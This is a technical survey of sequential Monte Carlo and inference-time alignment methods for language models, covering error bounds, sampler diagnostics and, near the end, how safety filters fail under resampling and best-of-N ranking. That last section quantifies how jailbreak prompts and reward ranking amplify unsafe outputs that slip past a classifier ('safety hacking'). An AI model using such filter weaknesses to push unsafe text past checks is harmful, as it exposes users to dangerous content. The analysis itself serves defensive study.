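A fixed η is wasteful because it has to suit the most extreme step in any text. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, use a single particle and train a function b(s), the baseline, to predict how high the next score is likely to be. The sampler accepts a proposed token with probability ψ(sa)/b(s), or always if that ratio exceeds 1. Acceptance is exact when no score exceeds the baseline, but raising the baseline slows sampling because more proposals are rejected. Tokens with scores above the baseline are sampled too rarely, and the user sets the permitted probability δ of such a score.

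Apart from training error, the distance between the output and guided decoding with the same ψ is at most

TV ≤ [2δ/(1 − c)²] · Σₜ exp(Jₜ)

Here c is the largest probability, over all prefixes, that a score exceeds the baseline, and Jₜ measures how poorly the baseline predicts the scores at step t. The expected number of draws at a step is at most exp(Jₜ)/(1 − c)², so a good baseline improves both accuracy and speed. Suppose log ψ has a standard deviation of 0.1 across possible next tokens, c is 0.5 and δ is 0.00001. Over 100 tokens, the bound is about 0.02, with at most about ten draws per token.

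This looks far better than two million particles, but the two bounds measure different distances. The one for SMC measures the distance to σ, while this one measures the distance to guided decoding, which itself drifts away from σ when ψ is wrong. Madhow and colleagues bound that second gap by

(e^(2B)/2) · √(sum over steps of the mean squared error of log ψ)

where B is the largest absolute value of the exponent βr(x). The factor in front is 3.7 for B = 1 and about 11,000 for B = 5. A hard constraint has no finite B, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Nor is there a number of particles to raise. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models* proves that a single guided particle without a correction step cannot become arbitrarily accurate unless the twist is perfect.

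The method saved computation in the experiments. Madhow and colleagues asked LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, for a story of three sentences that begin with the letters A, B and C. The reward was one third for each correct letter.

| Method | Average reward | Cost relative to one ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.766 | 1.0 |
| Best of 2 | 0.893 | 2.0 |
| Learned baseline, β = 3.3 | 0.885 | 1.2 |
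| Learned baseline, β = 10 | 0.917 | 1.6 |
| Stepwise rejection, fixed maximum, β = 10 | 0.923 | 12.6 |

These runs used δ = 0.5, where the error bound exceeds 1. Like SMC, the method worked far outside the range its guarantee covers.

### A limit for methods without look-ahead

SMC and SMC-RS decide which prefixes to keep before scoring any longer ones. Golowich and colleagues call such methods myopic, and prove that no myopic method works at every length with a fixed number of particles. The result assumes a coverage of 2 and a twist function that is always within a factor of e³, about 20, of the exact one. For any myopic method with fewer than log T / (4 log log T) particles, there is a problem where some set of texts has probability at least 1/2 under the target, but the method produces a text from that set with probability below T^(−1/5).

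The construction begins with a twist function that gives information about each bit one token late, so a single particle has to guess every bit. Two particles could keep both values of a bit until the score arrives. The next level delays the information about one bit until the end of a block and places a copy of the one-particle problem inside the block. A sampler that keeps both values has only one particle for each copy of the inner problem, and fails there. If it puts both particles on one value instead, it has to guess that bit. Further levels make samplers with three particles fail, then four, and so on, but the texts become enormously long.

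In practice, this lower limit is weak. The formula gives 0.9 particles for 1,000 tokens and 1.3 for a million, and it would rule out 32 particles only for a text of about 10³⁷⁶ tokens. The theorem proves that the required number of particles must grow with text length, but it leaves a wide gap between this slow growth and the T² of the general bound.

Some samplers do look ahead. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) describes one for power sampling that briefly continues particles whose prospects are unclear before resampling. The sampler discards these continuations after using them to decide which prefixes survive. A small trained network can replace the continuations by predicting the same preferences among prefixes from the model's internal state. Nobody has proved that this kind of look-ahead avoids the growth with T.

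### A test in which the target is known

Golowich and colleagues tested whether coverage and twist error matter in a real language model. They needed a target that they could sample exactly, so they gave Qwen3-0.6B two prompts. The base model p is its output distribution under the first prompt, and the target σ is its distribution under the second. The potential is the ratio of the two probabilities, and the exact twist is the same ratio for a prefix, which takes no more than two passes through the model to compute.

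To vary the twist error alone, they used the same prompt for p and σ, a request for a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace with the last human kingdom. They built 50 misleading twist functions from prompts that asked for the scene in other styles, such as a news article. Each twist function pushed the early tokens toward its own style and became exact by the last of the 64 tokens. Since p and σ were identical, ordinary sampling would have been exact, and all the error came from resampling on bad scores. With 32 particles, the twist error at the halfway point had a correlation of 0.81 with the sampling error over the 50 cases.

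A second experiment, on texts of 32 tokens, kept the twist exact and varied the target prompt. The authors used the average KL divergence per token between the target and base model as a stand-in for C. The sampling error was again larger when this divergence was larger. A third experiment raised the number of particles from 2 to 128. The error fell steadily, and SMC beat both best-of-N and importance sampling without resampling.

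These correlations support the choice of the two quantities, but they don't test the formula. The authors replaced chi-squared with KL because estimates of chi-squared were too noisy. They measured sampling error by comparing average log probabilities under the two prompts, and quite different distributions can have the same averages. They also say that the chi-squared values in these experiments are much larger than N, and that 32 particles are too few for the output distribution to be close to σ.

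### Higher accuracy with a worse twist

Results differ on mathematics problems. Golowich and colleagues ran SMC with 32 particles on MATH500, using a small Qwen2.5 model and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and returned the particle with the highest final score. They resampled after blocks of up to 64 tokens, ending each block at its last full stop or line break because the reward model was unreliable mid-sentence. With 100 runs per problem, they could compare methods on each problem separately, whereas earlier work had reported averages. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and more accurate on most AIME problems.

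They then picked ten MATH500 problems and made the reward model's scores sharper or flatter. This time they returned a random particle, so that the method of choosing an answer could not hide differences between the sets of particles. Accuracy was often higher when the twist error was larger, the opposite of what the theory of sampling error would suggest. The authors suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also remove some kinds of correct solution, which makes the chi-squared error very large. Ten problems and one pair of models are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that a better twist by this measure need not give better answers.

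For example, suppose the potential is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and the target splits its probability evenly between algebraic and geometric solutions.

| Sampler | Correct | TV from σ | χ²(σ‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows σ exactly | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Writes only algebraic solutions | 100% | 0.5 | infinite |
| Follows σ in 70% of runs, wrong in the rest | 70% | 0.3 | 0.43 |

The third sampler is closer to the target than the second by both measures of distance, but it gives wrong answers in 30% of runs. Someone who wants one correct solution should prefer the second. A researcher who wants to know how the model solves the problem when it succeeds would learn nothing about geometry from the second sampler.

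*Uniform Race* (2026) points out that a sampler's accuracy differs from that of the target σ by at most the total variation distance between them. If the target contains only correct solutions, a distance of 0.3 therefore guarantees at least 70% accuracy. However, a sampler can also be far from the target and still always be right. If the potential is an imperfect reward, more particles move the sampler's accuracy toward the target's, which may be lower than the base model's.

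The error bounds, the prompt-switching experiments, and Zhao and colleagues' comparison of learned twists by KL divergence are evidence about how faithfully a method samples from the target distribution σ. Most of the mathematics scores, including those for Puri and colleagues' particle filter and for entropic particle filtering, are evidence about whether a method finds a good answer. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Golowich and colleagues suggest that a theory of finding good answers should require only that a sampler cover some part of the target's probability.

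### More correct texts, worse votes

More accurate sampling can also fail to give better answers because of how a program combines several texts into one answer. Many systems take a vote, so whether the correct answer wins depends on the probability of the most common wrong answer as well as its own.

The example from Wang and colleagues showed that power sampling can make a wrong answer overtake the right one, and this can happen even when the right answer gains probability. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer by two solutions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and one wrong answer by a single solution with probability 0.35. The remaining 0.25 is spread over 25 solutions with different wrong answers. The correct answer leads by 0.40 to 0.35. With α = 2, power sampling nearly eliminates the 25 rare solutions. The correct answer rises to 0.44, but the main wrong answer rises to 0.54. A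 single draw is now more likely to be right, and eight draws contain a correct answer 99% of the time instead of 98%, but a vote over many draws changes from right to wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which more samples make a correct answer more likely to appear but, if the most common answer is wrong, also make the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

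Yang, Sun and Ma (August 2026) found this effect in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, which tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on benchmarks for code, mathematics and physics. They drew eight solutions per problem from each model and compared an equal vote with one weighted for the power target at α = 4. In one representative setting, the weighting raised the share of correct texts from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's lead over the top wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072. The weighting lowered final scores in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, with the largest drop, from 34.1% to 15.7%, for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics. The other two scores, both on code, rose by 1.4 and 1.8 points.

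Part of this damage may come from weight collapse rather than the power target. The "power" scores come from reweighting eight ordinary samples by p(x)³, so a gap of 2 in log probability changes the relative weight 400-fold. On long solutions, a single sample probably decides many of the votes. In the worst case, the weighted vote scored below a single ordinary sample, which got 21.5%. On 1,118 questions from another benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that a weighted vote over the eight particles of one Power-SMC run gave the same answer as a vote over eight separate runs in 99.55% of cases. But those particles came from Power-SMC, so the check doesn't show that reweighted ordinary samples behave the same way.

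The paper also shows that the same value of α has very different effects on different problems. For α close to 1, the KL divergence of the power target from the base model is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of log p(x), which differs widely between problems. The paper's remedy replaces the power target with one that suits voting better. It weights each of the eight texts by its probability rank, and the weight rises with rank but levels off near the top. Compared with the equal vote, this improved five of the nine scores and tied one, and the largest loss was one percentage point.

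## Testing whether the samples follow the target

Total variation distance and KL divergence both compare a sampler's output with the target σ, but an operator who needs SMC usually has no samples from σ. The operator can instead examine the particles' weights, the estimate Ẑ, and how much both vary from run to run. These are all computed from texts sampled from the proposal, so they can't show that the proposal never reaches some part of the target.

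### A high ESS can mark the worst runs

In the toy model with masking, texts that start with A have weight 0.1 and those that start with B have weight 0.9. With ten particles, the ESS and Ẑ depend only on how many start with B.

| Particles starting with B | Share of runs | ESS | Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 39% | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 19% | 4.0 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 6% | 4.6 | 0.34 |
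| 4 or more | 1% | 5.3 or more | 0.42 or more |

The ESS reaches its maximum only in runs that miss half of the target. If an operator distrusts uneven weights and discards every run with an ESS below 5, 96% of the remaining runs contain no text starting with B. The returned text then starts with A 97% of the time, compared with 62% when no runs are discarded and 90% for the base model.

Other measures of the weights have the same flaw. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) lists two alternatives, the perplexity of the normalised weights and the inverse of the largest normalised weight. When one particle starts with B, the perplexity is 6 and the inverse of the largest weight is 2. When none does, both are 10, like the ESS. The paper explains that such measures don't account for where the samples lie.

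*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes the ESS as a stand-in for a better measure that is intractable to compute. That measure is N times the variance of an estimate from N exact target samples, divided by the mean squared error of the same estimate from the N weighted samples. We can compute it for the toy model because the model is small. For estimating the probability of A with ten particles, the better measure is about 2.5, while the ordinary ESS averages 6.0.

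### Why the estimate of Z is usually too low

Ẑ equals Z on average for any number of particles, but a single run can still be far off. Suppose one text in 10,000 satisfies a constraint, and an operator draws 1,000 texts from the base model. In 90% of runs, no text passes and Ẑ is zero. In the rest, Ẑ is at least ten times Z, which brings the average back to Z. Repeating the run is a weak safeguard, because ten runs all give zero 37% of the time.

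Graded potentials behave similarly. In an earlier example, the base model writes random bits and the potential is e raised to the number of 1s. The target averages 73 1s in 100 bits, while the base model averages 50 and seldom exceeds 65. Most of Z therefore comes from texts that 1,000 draws are unlikely to include. The median estimate is about a tenth of the true Z, and about seven runs in eight give less than half of it.

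*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL(σ‖q)) draws if the log weights of target samples stay close to their average. With far fewer, Ẑ most likely underestimates Z. For the 100 bits, this gives about 66,000 draws. Calculating from the variance of the weights would give about 250 million, far more than necessary.

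Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the sample variance of the weights. If the sample misses the rare large weights, its variance will be too small. The same warning applies to the ESS, since N/ESS equals 1 plus the ratio of the weights' sample variance to their squared mean.

A sudden jump in Ẑ as draws accumulate is a warning sign, but it may come late. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives an example with infinite weight variance where the estimate of the normalising constant still makes large jumps at 100,000 draws. The paper stabilises the estimate by replacing the raw weights with smoothed ones. But smoothing can't add kinds of text that the proposal has not yet generated.

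Comparing several estimation methods isn't a conclusive check either, because very different algorithms can agree closely, with high confidence, on a value that is far from the truth. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) report this in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, and add that programming errors can badly distort an estimate with little outward sign.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

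Grosse and colleagues proposed a stronger check for estimates of constants like Z. An ordinary run tends to give too low a value, so they added a second kind of run, one that starts from an exact target sample and tends to give too high a value. Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea to SMC for language models. Their second kind of run, a seeded run, works as follows:

1. Put an exact sample from σ in one randomly chosen place among the N particles.
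2. Extend the other N − 1 particles with the proposal, while the exact sample supplies its own next token.
3. At each resampling, keep one copy of the exact sample's prefix in a random place. Fill the other places by weight as usual, which may add more copies of it.
4. Compute Ẑ from all N particles with the usual formula.

The derivation is short when there is no resampling. Let P be the probability that an ordinary run produces a particular set of texts x₁, …, x_N. A seeded run draws one of these texts from σ instead of q, and each place has a chance of 1/N of holding it. The seeded run therefore produces the same set with probability

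P\* = P · (1/N) Σⱼ σ(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ) = P · Ẑ/Z

because σ(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ) is the importance weight of xⱼ divided by Z. Zhao and colleagues prove that the relation also holds with resampling, if P and P\* refer to the full record of tokens and resampling choices. Taking logarithms gives log Ẑ = log Z + log(P\*/P). Averaging this over each kind of run gives

ordinary runs: average of log Ẑ = log Z − KL(P‖P\*)

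seeded runs: average of log Ẑ = log Z + KL(P\*‖P)

Neither divergence can be negative, so the first average is a lower bound on log Z and the second is an upper bound. The gap between them is the sum of the two divergences.

The gap also limits how far the returned text can be from the target. If we pick one text by weight from a seeded run, that text follows σ exactly. If we pick one from an ordinary run, it follows the sampler's output distribution, q_out. Keeping only one text from a record discards information, which can't increase a KL divergence. Therefore

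KL(q_out‖σ) + KL(σ‖q_out) ≤ upper bound − lower bound

The left side is the symmetrised KL divergence. The table gives both sides for the toy model with masking and no resampling, where log Z is −1.71.

| Particles | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | True symmetrised KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.99 | −1.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 10 | −1.80 | −1.63 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 100 | −1.72 | −1.71 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

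With more particles, the gap shrinks roughly like 1/N and the true divergence like 1/N², so the bound becomes increasingly cautious.

Seeded runs can expose a failure that ordinary runs usually miss. An earlier example set ψ(B) to 0.01 when the correct value was 0.9. With the twist-induced proposal and ten particles, about 90% of ordinary runs contain only texts starting with A. Every one of those runs has an ESS of 10 and a Ẑ of 0.091, about half of the true 0.18. If the exact sample in a seeded run starts with B, Ẑ is at least 0.90. Half of all exact samples start with B, so a handful of seeded runs will almost certainly reveal the failure. If ψ(B) were zero, an exact sample starting with B would have infinite weight, and the upper bound would be infinite too.

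The upper bound holds for the average over exact samples, so reusing one sample can mislead. Suppose the operator of the ten-particle masked sampler has one exact sample, which starts with A, and seeds every run with it. The average of log Ẑ is then −1.84, slightly below the −1.80 from ordinary runs. The two averages are close, as they would be for an excellent sampler, but the masked sampler still returns a text starting with A 62% of the time.

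### Where exact samples come from

Rejection sampling supplies exact samples whenever the base model meets the condition often enough. SMC is therefore easy to check on the targets where an operator needs it least. Zhao and colleagues used 2,000 exact samples to estimate the KL divergences in their comparison of learned twists. Collecting them for the toxic-story task took several hours, and they note that an ordinary user could probably collect far fewer.

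When they made that target stricter by raising the toxicity probability to a power β, such as 10, they had no exact samples and therefore no upper bound. Their evidence for β = 10 was a single coherent story about a girl whose thumb gets stuck in her shoe, which the classifier rated about 88% likely to be toxic. One example can show that the sampler is able to produce a suitable text, but not whether it produces different texts in the right proportions. Kim, Nam and Lee later showed that rejection sampling is still possible for this target, but it is very slow.

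A second way to get exact samples is to let the base model write the condition together with the text, as in the infilling task. This avoids rejecting samples, but the base model determines the continuation, and a user may want the text to lead into a much less likely one, for which no exact sample is available. Grosse and colleagues had the same problem in statistics. They could obtain exact samples for data simulated from a model, but knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data. They suggest testing on simulated data that resembles the real data, which gives a rough indication but no guarantee.

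Some physical simulations allow another way to get the average over the target in the KL formula. *Foresight* (2026) studies rare transitions from one state of a system to another. It starts the simulation in the rare state, lets the system relax back, and then reverses these paths in time. A language model writes only from left to right, so this method has no obvious counterpart for text.

### The toxic-story test of 2024

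Zhao and colleagues based their comparison of proposals on the two-sided bounds, using toxic stories with the 99% threshold. The TinyStories model wrote only ten tokens per story. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws, which implies a log Z of roughly −12 or −13. The researchers ran each sampler 20 times at each number of particles, with a different exact sample in every seeded run.

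The bounds met with far fewer particles when the proposal was twist-induced than when it was the base model. With the twist-induced proposal, resampling made no visible difference because the twist function had already guided the choice of tokens. Resampling only when the ESS was low gave results similar to resampling at every step.

Importance sampling from the base model, the case that failed, also shows why the bounds are more informative than the ESS. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the experiment added 10⁻¹⁶ to every text's potential. If no text passes the threshold, every weight is 10⁻¹⁶ and the ESS is N, its maximum. The lower bound, however, is about −36, far below any plausible log Z. A seeded run contains one text with weight 1, so Ẑ is about 1/N. With 1,000 particles, the upper bound is near −7, and the large gap between the bounds makes the failure obvious.

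This was good evidence that a learned proposal can sample a rare kind of text almost exactly, at least for ten tokens from a very small model. The check required rejection sampling to be feasible, and 20 exact samples can miss part of a target. A type of toxic story that makes up 5% of the target has a 36% chance of being absent from all 20. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) later built on the same twists and proposals to try to make a model less likely to produce such outputs.

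### The objection of 2026, and two replies

Golowich and colleagues object that these techniques guarantee tight bounds only if SMC is already accurate. If the exact samples are varied, a narrow gap between the bounds is good evidence that the sampler works. A wide gap could mean either that the output is far from σ or that the bound is loose. Golowich and colleagues used too few particles for accurate sampling in their own experiments, so they expected little from these techniques.

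They also point out that the gap in log Ẑ applies only to SMC, so it can't compare SMC with other methods. This is less of a limitation for samplers whose output probability q(x) is easy to compute, such as a fine-tuned model. With w(x) = p(x)φ(x)/q(x), the two divergences are

KL(q‖σ) = log Z − (average of log w over samples from q)

KL(σ‖q) = (average of log w over samples from σ) − log Z

Zhao and colleagues used these formulas to compare their twist-induced proposals with fine-tuned models. An error in log Z raises one divergence and lowers the other by the same amount for every method, so it doesn't change the ranking, and it cancels in the sum of the two. Best-of-N has no such simple formula for q(x). Loula and colleagues estimated a KL-based score for several kinds of sampler, but because they didn't know Z, they could only rank the samplers.

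One reply to the objection is to test SMC on a task with a known target, as Golowich and colleagues did in their prompt-switching experiments. Such a test shows how a sampler responds to a controlled fault, but not whether it also works on the target the operator cares about.

The other reply is to use a weaker measure of distance that is easy to estimate. For each token position, under both prompts, it takes the absolute difference between the average log probability in the sampler's texts and the average in target texts, then adds up these differences. The true value is zero if the two distributions are identical. The estimates were positive in all the experiments.

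Keeping the positions separate matters because an average over whole texts can miss a difference between the samples and the target. If the toy model has one valid completion after A and one after B, both valid texts have probability 0.09 under the base model, so the average log probability of a whole text is the same for any mix of A and B. At the first token, however, the averages for masking and for the target differ by 0.88.

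Even so, a discrepancy of zero doesn't prove that two distributions are equal. Suppose the base prompt produces two random bits, and the target prompt produces 01 or 10 with equal probability. A sampler that always writes 01 misses half of the target. But in both 01 and 10, each bit has probability one half under the base prompt, while under the target prompt the first bit has probability one half and the second has probability 1. The discrepancy is therefore exactly zero, although the total variation distance between the sampler and the target is 0.5.

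### Which failures each check would miss

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS and similar measures | One run | A few particles with most of the weight | Parts of the target that no particle reached |
| Variation in Ẑ | Several runs | Unstable weights | A part of the target that every run misses |
| Average log Ẑ | Several runs | Which sampler has the better lower bound | How far either sampler is from σ |
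| Two-sided bounds | Varied exact samples | Texts that the sampler wrongly neglects | Types of text absent from the exact samples |
| Task with a known target | A target built for the test | The effect of a controlled fault | Faults specific to the real target |
| Log-probability discrepancy | Samples from both distributions | Different average log probabilities | Differences that leave those averages unchanged |

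When the real target is too rare for rejection sampling, an operator can still apply the two-sided bounds to a looser version of it, such as one with a lower toxicity threshold, and then tighten the condition until rejection sampling becomes impractical. If the gap between the bounds widens, the sampler may be failing, and adding particles should narrow it again. Even if the gap stays small, the real target remains untested, and Grosse and colleagues caution that success on easy instances may not carry over to hard ones.

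All of these checks take the potential φ as given. If a classifier accepts texts that it should reject, rejection sampling with that classifier lets them into the supposedly exact samples. The upper and lower bounds can then meet at the normalising constant of the wrong target.

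## What the failures mean for safety filtering

A safety filter is a classifier that accepts or rejects a text as safe. A developer can use one as the potential, with φ̂(x) = 1 if the filter accepts x and 0 if it rejects x. The hat is a reminder that a trained classifier only approximates real safety. The target is then the base model conditioned on acceptance,

σ(x) = p(x)φ̂(x) / Z

where Z is the probability that the filter accepts an ordinary sample. A perfect sampler for σ guarantees that the text it returns has passed the filter. It does not guarantee that the text is safe, because σ also contains false acceptances, the unsafe texts that the filter passes.

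### Refusing or sampling again

Suppose a filter passes 5% of unsafe texts and 98% of safe ones. A user sends a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training, and 90% of the base model's outputs are now unsafe. Then

Z = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.045 + 0.098 = 0.143

A program that draws one text and refuses if it fails the filter will show an unsafe text 4.5% of the time, show a safe one 9.8% of the time, and refuse the remaining 85.7% of the time. A program that keeps drawing until a text passes always answers, but 31% of its answers are unsafe (0.045/0.143). This is exact rejection sampling from σ, and it takes seven draws on average. An SMC sampler that sampled exactly from σ might need less computation, but it would show unsafe texts as often as the second program.

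Among the texts that users actually see, 31% are unsafe under either rule. The refusing program is safer only because it seldom answers. The difference between the two rules depends heavily on the prompt:

| Unsafe share of the base model's outputs | Draws per accepted text | Unsafe text shown, refusing after one failure | Unsafe text shown, drawing until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
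| 50% | 1.9 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 4.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 17 | 5.0% | 83% |

A system that refuses after one failure shows an unsafe text at most 5% of the time, because the filter accepts only 5% of unsafe texts. Drawing again until a text passes can push that rate above 5%. Acceptance divides the odds that a text is unsafe by 0.98/0.05, or about 20, so the nine-to-one odds on the jailbreak prompt become roughly one to two. To reduce the unsafe share on that prompt to 1%, the filter would have to pass only about 0.1% of unsafe texts. Steering saves the most computation when Z is small, but with a filter like this one, a small Z also means that many of the accepted texts are unsafe.

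A second filter helps if it makes different mistakes. With two filters of this quality and independent errors, the unsafe share on the jailbreak prompt falls from 31% to 2.3%, but it stays at 31% if both filters pass the same unsafe texts. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) analyzes a similar case for combined reward models with normally distributed scores. When the scores have a correlation of 0.5, combining any number of equally good models performs no better than combining two uncorrelated ones. The paper's experiments cover visual questions and mathematics, not safety.

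An operator can also compromise by allowing at most R draws, which makes the chance of a refusal (1 − Z)^R. On the jailbreak prompt, a limit of five draws gives a refusal 46% of the time and an unsafe text 17% of the time. With a limit of ten, refusals fall to 21% and unsafe texts rise to 25%.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) analyses the same trade-off for a sampler that compares several models instead of using a classifier. In each round, the sampler draws a text from one of k models chosen at random and computes the probability each model gives it. It accepts the text with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k. It therefore seldom accepts a text that has a high probability under only one model. After R failed rounds the sampler abstains, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is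 now the chance of acceptance in one round.

For any definition of unsafe, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For a version that never abstains, the bound has 1/Z in place of R, and Kalai and colleagues prove that no other sampler that always answers can match this bound. The filter example also has the factor 1/Z, since 4.5% divided by 0.143 is 31%.

In a small test with an image model, one of three sources hid a fake credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the sampler never returned a picture with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Long texts are harder because even two safe models may give very different probabilities to the same text, which makes Z tiny. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that frequent abstention makes the method less useful, and proposes a variant that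 never abstains and tries to identify the unsafe models.

### Safety hacking

Many systems also rank the accepted texts with a reward model and return the best one. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (August 2026), Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto show how this ranking can make a small filter error much worse. Their "constrained best-of-N" draws N texts independently, removes those the filter rejects and returns the remaining text with the highest learned reward, or abstains if none remain. Safety hacking occurs when the returned text passed the filter but is unsafe.

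Unsafe outputs can have two causes, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the presence of unsafe texts among the accepted ones. Amplification is the extra probability that ranking gives those texts, which depends on how the reward model scores the best safe and unsafe candidates.

To see how amplification grows with N, pick any reward level t. Let a be the probability that an ordinary sample is safe, accepted and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe sample. If no safe accepted text among the N scores above t but at least one unsafe accepted text does, the method must return an unsafe text. The chance of safety hacking is therefore at least

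(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

Suppose that 1% of the base model's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe text that passes. If t is the highest score among those safe texts, a is 0 and b is 0.01, so the bound is 1 − 0.99^N. This is 0.63 for 100 samples and 0.99 for 500.

If unsafe texts become far more common than safe ones at high reward levels, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows, even if some safe texts score higher. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the filter and the reward model are both accurate on average. In their example, a fraction ε of outputs is unsafe but accepted, and both models have a root-mean-square error proportional to √ε. With ε = 0.001, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of an unsafe answer.

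In a simulation, 39% of outputs were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe accepted texts had a lower true reward than the safe ones (0.2 against 0.8), but the noise in their learned reward had a larger standard deviation (1.0 against 0.2). The share of returned texts that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the accepted texts kept the share near its starting level, so ranking them by learned reward caused the increase.

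#### Limiting the amplification

Let κ be the unsafe share of the target σ, which is 31% on the jailbreak prompt. For any sampler that returns only accepted texts, with output distribution q_out, Wachi and colleagues prove that

|P(unsafe) − κ| ≤ √[χ²(q_out‖σ) · κ(1 − κ)]

If κ is 1% and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the unsafe share is at most 11%. If the divergence is zero, the unsafe share is exactly κ. Coverage control, which keeps the divergence small, therefore limits amplification but does not change contamination.

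They also show that, for a filter that answers only yes or no, κ is at most the filter's mean squared error divided by Z. Although the filter in the example classifies 95.3% of texts correctly on the jailbreak prompt, its error of 0.047 divided by a Z of 0.143 gives a bound of 33%, close to the true κ of 31%.

Their constrained pessimistic sampler puts coverage control into practice. It clips the learned reward r to a fixed range and multiplies each accepted text's probability by

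max(0, (r(x) − λ)/γ)

where γ sets the strength and λ makes the average factor equal 1. This factor grows in a straight line with the reward, whereas an exponential tilt grows much faster. The divergence from σ can't exceed the width of the reward range divided by γ, however many samples the program draws.

#### The language-model experiments

Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 893 harmful prompts, and used 714 of the prompts for the test. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and used a separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark to determine which accepted responses counted as unsafe. They ranked the same responses with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork. The table gives the share of returned answers that were unsafe, excluding abstentions.

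| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Best of 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| – no safe response had passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| – an unsafe response outranked the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

A larger N made the answers less safe when Beaver ranked the responses, but safer when Skywork ranked the same responses with the same filter decisions. The rise in unsafe answers under Beaver therefore came from its ranking. The pessimistic sampler does not always help. With Skywork at N = 256, 8.7% of the sampler's answers were unsafe, a higher rate than with plain best-of-N.

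The risk was already 9.1% before any ranking, and the worst ranking added about four points. This is far below the near-certain failure in the simulation, though N only went up to 256. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of these cases may be harmless responses on which two classifiers disagreed.

#### What this implies for particle methods

The best-of-N theorems require independent samples, and Wachi and colleagues exclude beam search, tree search and other stepwise methods. They suspect that repeatedly steering toward high scores could amplify filter errors more strongly, but they have not shown this. The implications for SMC are inferred from its target distribution.

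If the potential is the filter alone, the unsafe share converges to κ as particles are added. If the potential also contains a reward, φ(x) = φ̂(x)exp(βr(x)), the unsafe share converges to a value that depends on β. Suppose κ is 1% and the reward model scores every unsafe text the filter accepts one unit higher than the safe ones. At β = 5, the target is 60% unsafe, so adding particles moves the output's unsafe share toward 60%, and only a larger β would raise that limit.

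This protection disappears when a system returns the particle with the highest reward, as several of the mathematics systems do. Such a system makes its final choice the same way best-of-N does, but from particles that resampling has already pushed toward high rewards. It could plausibly find an unsafe text with a mistakenly high reward using fewer samples than best-of-N needs, but nobody has measured this.

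The coverage bound does not assume independent samples, so it also holds for SMC. But to use it, an operator must know χ²(q_out‖σ), which is very hard to estimate for a particle method. A guarantee in total variation distance gives a similar limit. If the output distribution is within 0.05 of σ and κ is 1%, at most 6% of the returned texts are unsafe.

### How the sampler's own failures affect a filter

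In the cases so far, the sampler worked perfectly and all the errors came from the filter. A sampler that collapses or has a poor proposal causes additional problems.

#### No varied fallback

If a slower check, such as a human reviewer, rejects the returned text, the operator may want to offer another particle instead. When ten texts for the jailbreak prompt are accepted independently, the chance that all ten are unsafe is about 1 in 100,000. After many rounds of resampling, however, most particles share an opening. If all ten do, and that opening decides whether the text is safe, all ten are unsafe 31% of the time, and the nine spare texts are no use as a fallback. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that resampling reduced the number of distinct four-token sequences in the final set, and that SMC could raise the reward only by reducing diversity.

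An operator who wants a real second opinion should start a new run.

#### No accepted text

When the base model is the proposal and the filter checks only finished texts, all ten particles fail on the jailbreak prompt in 21% of runs. Refusing to answer in those runs keeps the risk low, but restarting until a run succeeds raises the risk back to the level of always answering.

A better proposal reduces these failures, but if unsafe texts that pass the filter are easier to generate than safe ones, a learned proposal will produce too many of them. The importance weights correct the proportions only when there are enough particles, so a small run can return unsafe texts at a rate above κ.

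#### Filters on unfinished text

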